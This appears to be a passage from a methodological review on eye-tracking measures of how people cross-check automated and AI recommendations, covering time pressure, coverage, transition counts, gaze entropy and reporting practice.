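People changed their answers most often when they had the least time. But as Hua and colleagues point out, they had also made more mistakes, so an accurate system disagreed with them more often. Dividing the changes by the number of initial mistakes gives about 48% with 2 seconds and 46% with 10. The comparison is rough because some people changed answers that had been right, but it suggests that people may have been about equally willing to change their minds with either amount of time.

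Shorter viewing times did not detectably increase how often participants accepted the system's errors, but there were only two errors at each viewing time. The faces had also disappeared before the advice came, so participants could not look at them again. This design can measure reliance on advice under time pressure, but not cross-checking.

The effect of a deadline depends on whether it falls before or after the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time for initial observation and for the final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision, while the effect of observation time depended on the task. So extra time doesn't always make people more independent of an aid. Some people may use the extra time to check the advice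 and find that it is right, which only a record of where they looked could show.

Counts of how often people use an aid have a similar weakness. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who matched missiles to missions with the help of automation. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

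### Deadlines remove the hard cases

A deadline can also change which cases are left to analyse. El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, tracked the gaze of 39 people as they looked for objects in a virtual living room without an aid. Some searches had a three-second limit and others had none. Successful searches were 0.55 seconds shorter on average with the limit. But a search that took five seconds could succeed only without the limit, so the two sets of successful searches were not equally difficult.

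When the researchers compared only searches that took three seconds or less, they no longer detected a difference in search time. With the time limit, people still took 66 milliseconds longer to reach the target, but spent 83 milliseconds less confirming that it was the right object. Their average dwell on each object was also 25 milliseconds shorter, while the number of objects they looked at did not detectably change.

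Shorter dwells can distort coverage if the analyst counts a gauge as read only after a minimum dwell. Suppose an operator usually looks at the temperature gauge for 210 milliseconds, but for 185 under time pressure. With a 200-millisecond cut-off, the gauge counts as read in the first case and missed in the second, although the operator looked at it both times. This is another reason to try more than one cut-off.

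Dropping slow cases made sense in a search experiment, but in a study of checking it could remove the cases that people check most carefully, since those may last longest when there is no deadline. It is better to keep every case and cut all the records off at the same point, for example by counting only looks in the first 10 seconds. Someone who decides after six seconds has finished checking, so their count at six seconds is also their count at 10.

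### Pacing and reliability together

Time pressure can hide an effect of reliability on cross-check counts. Suppose an operator makes eight cross-checks in 20 seconds with a 50% reliable aid, five of them in the first 10 seconds. With a 95% reliable aid, the same operator makes three, all in the first 10 seconds. If cases last only 10 seconds, the counts are five and three, so the difference between the aids shrinks from five cross-checks to two, even though the operator treats each aid just as before.

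If the operator instead made only one cross-check of the 95% reliable aid in a 10-second case, the deadline alone couldn't explain the drop, because there was still time for all three. The operator would have changed how they used the aid. That might be sensible, because time pressure makes each check a greater burden and may make it less effective. In the earlier example, where a check lost 2 points and an accepted error lost 100, checking was worthwhile up to a reliability of 98%. If a hurried check loses 8 points and catches only 80% of errors, the limit falls to 1 − 8 / (0.8 × 100), or 90%. The operator should then stop checking the 95% reliable aid but keep checking the 50% reliable one.

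Some experiments have varied both time pressure and the reliability of the aid, though without measuring cross-checks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an aid. Under time pressure they were more likely to depend on the aid, and their overall performance improved when its reliability was high but suffered when it was low. But having time to check doesn't guarantee that people will check well. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describes the earlier finding that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone.

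Rieger and colleagues varied the time limit and gave participants an aid for half of the bags. The aid's reliability was always 85%. Participants uncovered less of the weapon-free bags when they had the aid, but the researchers found no evidence that participants depended on it more under the shorter limit. The researchers suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild. Participants also had little reason to depend on the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it.

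Researchers need to test at least two levels of aid reliability at each pace to find out whether time pressure changes checking differently for more and less reliable aids. They can then compare cross-checks and coverage over the same number of seconds, on cases that both aids get right.

### Running the comparison

Before choosing deadlines, researchers should find out how long a complete check takes. They can ask pilot participants to read the message and both gauges as fast as they can and then press a button. If nobody manages it in less than six seconds, a five-second deadline makes complete coverage impossible, and low coverage would not be evidence of complacency.

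The study should also include a self-paced condition, to show how much people check when they can take as long as they like and how much pressure each deadline creates. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people matched faces in five to six seconds when they had no time limit, so their own 10-second condition probably put little pressure on most participants. Similarly, if people in the pump study usually decide within eight seconds without a deadline, a 20-second limit will put little pressure on them.

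A visible countdown can draw gaze away from the evidence. Rieger and colleagues displayed one above the X-ray, while El Iskandarani and Riggs did not show one, to avoid diverting people's gaze. If an experiment needs a visible timer, the timer should have its own area of interest and also appear in the self-paced condition, perhaps counting up instead of down.

For the main comparison, the analyst sets the window to the shortest deadline and starts it when the recommendation appears. A plot of the average number of cross-checks made by each second is more informative. If the lines for the two paces overlap until the shorter deadline, the deadline has only cut checking short. If the line for the faster pace rises more steeply, people have sped up. If it stays lower, they have checked less from the start. The analyst can plot coverage the same way.

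The analyst should report cross-checks per case and per minute, together with the average decision time. If the two rates move in opposite directions, readers can use the decision time to see why.

A statistical model can estimate how cross-checks depend on decision time, instead of assuming that they rise in proportion to it:

log(expected cross-checks) = a + b × (fast pace) + k × log(seconds taken)

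Here b is the effect of the faster pace after allowing for decision time, and "fast pace" is 1 for the faster condition and 0 for the slower one. The model is equivalent to comparing rates per minute if k is 1 and counts per case if k is 0. In the opening example, doubling the time raises cross-checks from five to eight. If time is the only reason for the increase, k is about 0.68, so neither comparison is quite right. The model should also allow for differences between people and between cases, since some people look around more and some cases take longer to check.

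Estimating k requires decision times that vary within each pace. If everyone uses all 20 seconds in one condition and all 10 in the other, the model can't separate the effect of pace from the effect of time.

Decision time is also partly a result of checking, so adjusting for it can remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose a self-paced operator makes four cross-checks in 10 seconds with one aid and two in 5 seconds with another. The operator checked the second aid half as much and decided sooner as a result, but the rate is 24 per minute with both, so a model that adjusts for time could find no difference between the aids. Researchers should therefore report the model both with and without decision time, and rely on the unadjusted counts when people could choose how long to take.

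## Choosing an index and testing the choice

A good index of checking should pass four tests. First, it should rise when a person compares more of the needed evidence with the recommendation. An operator who compares both gauges with the pump message should score higher than one who reads the flow gauge twice.

Second, the index should stay the same when only the pace or the layout changes. Weng and colleagues report that Goldberg and Kotval found more fixations, and transitions between more pairs of areas, on a poorly organised interface than on a well-organised one. The extra eye movements people make when hunting for a gauge are not extra checks. A short deadline can reduce checking itself, and then the index should fall. The index fails this test only if it changes while people compare the same evidence as before.

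Third, the index should measure checking on a single case, because an operator who checks most messages can still accept the one that matters without checking it. Fourth, the index should be related to whether people catch the aid's errors, and this test should count only looks made before the person could have noticed the error.

| Index | More needed evidence compared | Only pace or layout changes | Single case | Catching errors |
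|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dwell time on raw data | May rise, but so does a long look at one gauge | Rises if a gauge is hard to read | Usable | Weak link |
| Coverage | Rises until complete | Steady if there is time for a full check | Usable | Clear link in one AutoCAMS experiment, none detected in another |
| Cross-checks per case | Usually rises, but repeats count too | Falls in short cases, depends on layout | Usable but coarse | Little evidence |
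| Cross-checks per minute | May fall if people read carefully | Can rise or fall with pace | Unstable | Little evidence |
| Round trips | Usually rises, but misses comparisons from memory | Falls in short cases, rises if the message is hard to remember | Usable but coarse | Little evidence |
| SGE | Can rise or fall | Depends on how gaze spreads over the layout | Too few dwells | No consistent link |
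| GTE | Can rise or fall | Too low in short records | Too few transitions | No consistent link |

Coverage comes closest to passing, but it records only that someone looked at the evidence, not that they compared it with the message. Round trips are a better sign of comparison, but they don't show how much of the evidence the person used.

An analyst can combine the two by counting a necessary gauge only if the person visited it between two looks at the message. This linked coverage is 50%, 100% and 0% for the sequences A, B and C from the transition counts. Ordinary coverage for C is 100%, although C includes only one look at the message.

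Linked coverage is too strict for some people. An operator scores 0% if they read both gauges, then read the message and decide from memory, or if they read the message, see a steady temperature and immediately press Reject. Linked coverage should therefore be used alongside ordinary coverage, and it needs the same testing as any other index.

### Fixations against entropy in surgery

Few studies compare several gaze indices on the same task, but *Misjudging the Machine* (Cho, Taylor and Unberath, 2024) does. Its participants checked the output of software that aligns a 3D scan taken before an operation with an X-ray taken during it. The display drew the scan's outline on the X-ray, and participants judged how far the two were misaligned.

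The researchers recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing, but excluded 12 because the eye tracking failed. They divided each image into squares and gave more weight to squares where the scan and the X-ray matched poorly, since these were the most informative. They then multiplied the number of fixations in each square by its weight and added up the results:

weighted fixation count = Σ w(i) × f(i)

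Here w(i) is the weight of square i and f(i) is the number of fixations in it. Suppose two people each make 10 fixations. One puts eight in squares with a weight of 0.9 and two in squares with a weight of 0.1, for a score of 7.4. The other does the reverse and scores 2.6. The researchers weighted viewing time in the same way.

| Measure | Slope against assessment error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted fixation count | −0.219 | 0.016 |
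| Weighted viewing time | −0.220 | 0.022 |
| SGE | −0.074 | 0.216 |
| GTE | 0.007 | 0.943 |

People who looked more at the informative squares made smaller errors, while neither entropy measure had a detectable relation to error. However, the entropy formulas in the paper contain no weights, so they don't take account of where the evidence was, as the other measures do. An unweighted fixation count might have done as badly as entropy. The advantage would then come from knowing which squares mattered, much as coverage depends on a list of necessary readings.

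The results are also imprecise. Estimated roughly from the p-values, the 95% confidence intervals are −0.40 to −0.04 for the fixation count and −0.19 to 0.20 for GTE. These intervals overlap a good deal, so 10 people are too few to establish that the fixation count predicts errors better than GTE.

All four measures also changed with the display. Participants saw the outline alone, the outline with circles around possible mismatches, and the outline with arrows towards features that might match better. Compared with the outline alone, the circles changed every measure, and the arrows changed the fixation count and viewing time. These additions may have changed how people checked, so the differences can't be attributed to layout alone. An earlier study by the same group found that people judged alignment better with some displays than with others, and if a display affected both gaze and error,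 it could have produced part of the relation between them.

### Two areas in a drone simulator

In *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation*, Maeng and Itoh (2025) had 40 people supervise a simulated drone that flew itself over a city. One side of the screen showed the drone's camera view and the other showed the control station, with its map and flight data. Each person dealt with four emergencies: an approaching bird, a flock of birds, a sudden strong wind and a burning building.

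Neither GTE (p = 0.140) nor SGE (p = 0.252) differed detectably between emergencies, but the transition probabilities between the camera view and the control station did (p = 0.004). People looked from the camera view to the control station more often with the single bird and the fire than with the flock. Maeng and Itoh suggest that the single bird and the smoke from the fire were easy to predict, which left time to plan a detour on the map, whereas the flock needed constant watching.

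Entropy can fail to detect a change like this because swapping the areas' labels doesn't alter its value. Suppose gaze leaves the camera view after 20% of fixations there, and leaves the control station after 30%. The camera view then gets 60% of fixations in the long run. If the two probabilities swap, its share falls to 40%, but SGE is 0.97 bits and GTE 0.79 bits in both cases. Maeng and Itoh acknowledge that having just two areas may have made entropy less sensitive, and recommend dividing the control station into smaller areas.

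The transition result also has problems. In a two-area matrix, the probabilities of staying in the camera view and of leaving it add up to 100%, so any difference between emergencies must be the same size for both. But the paper reports test statistics of 0.29 for staying and 4.68 for leaving, so the researchers can't have tested those row percentages.

They may have tested each move's share of all transitions instead. That would explain why the statistic is 4.68 in both directions, because gaze has to return to the camera view before it can leave again, so the two counts differ by at most one. The two significant results are therefore at best one finding. But the two shares should also rise and fall together, and the paper describes fewer moves to the control station with the flock and more moves back.

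The drone study also had no recommendation to check, so it isn't evidence that transitions measure checking. It does provide evidence that a transition matrix can reveal changes that entropy misses.

### Predicting agreement and predicting errors

Cao and Huang's block puzzle included an AI recommendation, and a later analysis of the same recordings counted gaze shifts between the recommendation, the picture and the answer grid. Cao, Ke and colleagues (*Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, 2023) tried to predict from the first half of each trial how closely the person's final answer would match the recommendation.

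The more often people moved their gaze to the suggestion, the more they agreed with it (coefficient 0.20). The strongest predictor of agreement was how well their own initial answer matched the suggestion (0.56). The model did not include moves from the suggestion to the picture, which are the clearest cross-checks in this task.

That doesn't make cross-checks a bad index. Checking usually leads people to agree with correct suggestions and disagree with wrong ones, so it has no simple relation to agreement. Cao and colleagues point out that their models predict reliance, not whether the reliance is appropriate.

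Sun and colleagues provide a closer test, because a person who answers correctly after wrong advice has rejected the error. On trials with wrong advice, models that used only gaze scored between 0.46 and 0.61 (0.5 is chance) at predicting who would answer correctly. The models used fixations, saccades, viewing times and pupil size for each area, but not transitions between areas, so cross-checks might have predicted correct answers better.

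Across all trials, models that used only background information about each person, such as their experience with AI and general trust in technology, scored between 0.58 and 0.64, at least as well as the gaze-only models. A short questionnaire is much cheaper than an eye tracker, so researchers who propose a gaze index as a predictor of errors should show that adding it to a questionnaire improves prediction.

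### Recognising over-reliance as it happens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model around verification in *RelEYEance*. They recorded eye movements while people monitored for targets with AI alarms, in a time-critical task like those drone operators do. People had to balance deciding quickly against verifying the alarms. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and these differences affected performance.

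Wu and colleagues then tested the model in a second user study and found that it could reliably detect over- and under-reliance while people worked. A separate study is a much stronger test than reporting how well a model fits the recordings it was fitted to. They have also made their code and data public, so other researchers can test whether the model does better than a simple measure such as coverage.

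They suggest using such a model to warn people when they rely on the AI too much or too little. The usefulness of these warnings would depend heavily on how common over-reliance is. Suppose people over-rely on 50 of 1,000 alarms, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also flags 10% of the others. It will flag 45 cases correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three warnings will be false, and operators might soon learn to ignore them.

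A reminder to look at the temperature gauge would be less of a problem where there is a list of necessary readings, because the operator would know exactly what the reminder meant.

### When entropy is the better choice

Entropy is most useful when a display has many areas, nobody can agree on which evidence a person needs, and the researcher wants to study scanning as a whole. For example, *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* used a prototype control room system for responding to nuclear accidents, with hundreds of changing elements over several screens. The researchers could not define stable areas because the boundaries and relevance of each area could shift with the task. They instead measured the entropy of a gaze heatmap, which describes how widely people looked and does not require defined areas.

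A count of cross-checks would be hard to define on such a display, and a full transition matrix would be mostly empty. An entropy measure can still show whether a new layout leads operators to concentrate on one screen. Share of viewing time could also show this if each screen were treated as one area, but not if the neglected parts were scattered across the screens.

The researcher also has to know whether higher or lower entropy is better for the task. *Structural Coupling Between Shannon Entropy and Dwell-Time Entropy* describes findings that operators in nuclear emergencies had lower entropy when they had better situation awareness (a grasp of what was going on). The suggested reason is that they concentrated on the important areas.

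Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, which used a simulated car that drove itself until the driver had to take over. Drivers with better situation awareness spread their attention over more areas. A linear relation between SGE and awareness appeared in only one of three periods, from when the driver noticed the hazard until the end. By then, drivers may have been looking around more widely because of the hazard.

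Both results are plausible. A driver taking over has to find out about the whole road, while an operator in an emergency may already know which readings matter. Researchers should therefore predict the direction from the task before collecting data, and measure awareness separately to test the prediction.

There is less reason to use entropy once an aid makes a specific recommendation. Entropy can describe how the operator monitored the room before the recommendation appeared, and coverage can describe whether they then checked it.

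### What to measure besides gaze

Coverage can be complete even if someone doesn't take in what they look at. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an experiment in which Sarter and colleagues set a Boeing 747-400's automation to a mode that would keep the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Of 20 pilots, four made sure that the correct mode was on in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

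A measure of whether pilots had looked at the mode would have counted those nine as having checked it. They may not have noticed which mode it was, or may have noticed without understanding what it would do. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which fits either explanation.

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a pilot's gaze may not match their attention. A pilot may look at an instrument while their mind wanders or while they concentrate on a radio message. Stress and tiredness can also narrow attention, and some pilots have kept pushing the nose down for as long as 10 seconds while a "terrain, terrain" alarm sounded.

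As a remedy, they propose finding out whether performance breaks down at looking, awareness, understanding or action. They suggest that appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard", because an operator who does the right thing has probably completed the earlier steps. When the task is to check a recommendation, this measure works only if the aid is wrong, because people can accept a correct recommendation without reading it.

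Questions can measure some of what gaze data miss. To test awareness, an experimenter can briefly hide the display and ask for the current temperature, but this interrupts the task and may make people more watchful. Asking afterwards avoids this but relies on memory. To test understanding, the experimenter can ask what zero flow and a steady temperature mean together. If an operator can't answer, the problem is training, and looking at the gauges more often wouldn't have helped.

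### Trying out an index

Researchers can test an index in a pilot study. They might ask 10 people to handle the pump cases in three ways: accepting the message without looking at the gauges, reading only the flow gauge, and comparing both gauges with the message. A good index will rank the three ways from least to most checking for nearly every person and on most individual cases.

The next step is to keep the instructions the same but move the gauges or change the deadline, while leaving enough time for a full check. The scores should barely change. An index that fails this test is unlikely to do better in the main study, but one that passes could still fail there, because people who follow instructions may move their eyes more deliberately than people who check without being told to.

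Testing whether an index is linked to errors takes more people. Suppose 40 operators each see one wrong message, and half of them have complete coverage. If 16 of those 20 catch the error (80%), compared with 10 of the other 20 (50%), a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10 despite the large difference. Adding people is usually safer than adding wrong messages, which would provide more data but would also make the aid less reliable and so may change how people check.

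Researchers should also choose the main index before they see the results. If they test seven independent indices at the usual 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 30%. The indices in the table overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

### Which pair to use

Two measures are usually enough, provided they cover each other's weaknesses.

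| Type of task | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Message and evidence are separate, and the necessary readings are known | Coverage before the decision | Round trips per case |
| The same task with a tight deadline | Coverage at a fixed time after the message appears | Time to the first look at the reading that would expose an error |
| The aid marks its recommendation on the evidence | Whether the person looked at the region that would expose an error | Viewing time on that region |
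| People have to click to open the evidence | Coverage from the click log | Viewing time on each opened reading |
| People watch for faults that the aid has not reported | Longest gap between looks at each gauge | Time from a change in a gauge to the next look at it |
| Large display with no agreed list of evidence | SGE, or heatmap entropy if areas are not stable | GTE, with the transition matrix if there are areas |

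For the pump message, coverage shows whether the operator saw the evidence needed to check it, and round trips between the message and the evidence give some indication of whether they compared the two. With a tight deadline, people may have no time to go back to the message, so the time to the first look at the decisive evidence is more informative. When the aid displays its output directly on top of the evidence, looking from one to the other produces no transition to count.

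The longest gap between looks suits monitoring because an average can hide a dangerous lapse. An operator who looks at a gauge 60 times in 10 minutes does so every 10 seconds on average, but could still have gone two minutes without looking at it. Mumaw and Billman call the time between looks at an area its neglect latency.

### What to report

- The necessary readings for each recommendation, and how the researchers chose them.
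- The size and spacing of the areas, the eye tracker's error, and the treatment of looks outside every area.
- When each record starts and ends, how much data the tracker lost, and how many people the researchers excluded.
- The average number of cross-checks and the average decision time in each condition, as well as any rate.
- For entropy, the full formula and the number of transitions per person.
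- Results for correct and wrong recommendations separately, with looks before the person could have noticed an error separate from later ones.
- The share of cases with complete coverage, and how many commission errors followed it.
- Which index the researchers chose as the main one before collecting data, and the results for every other index they tried.
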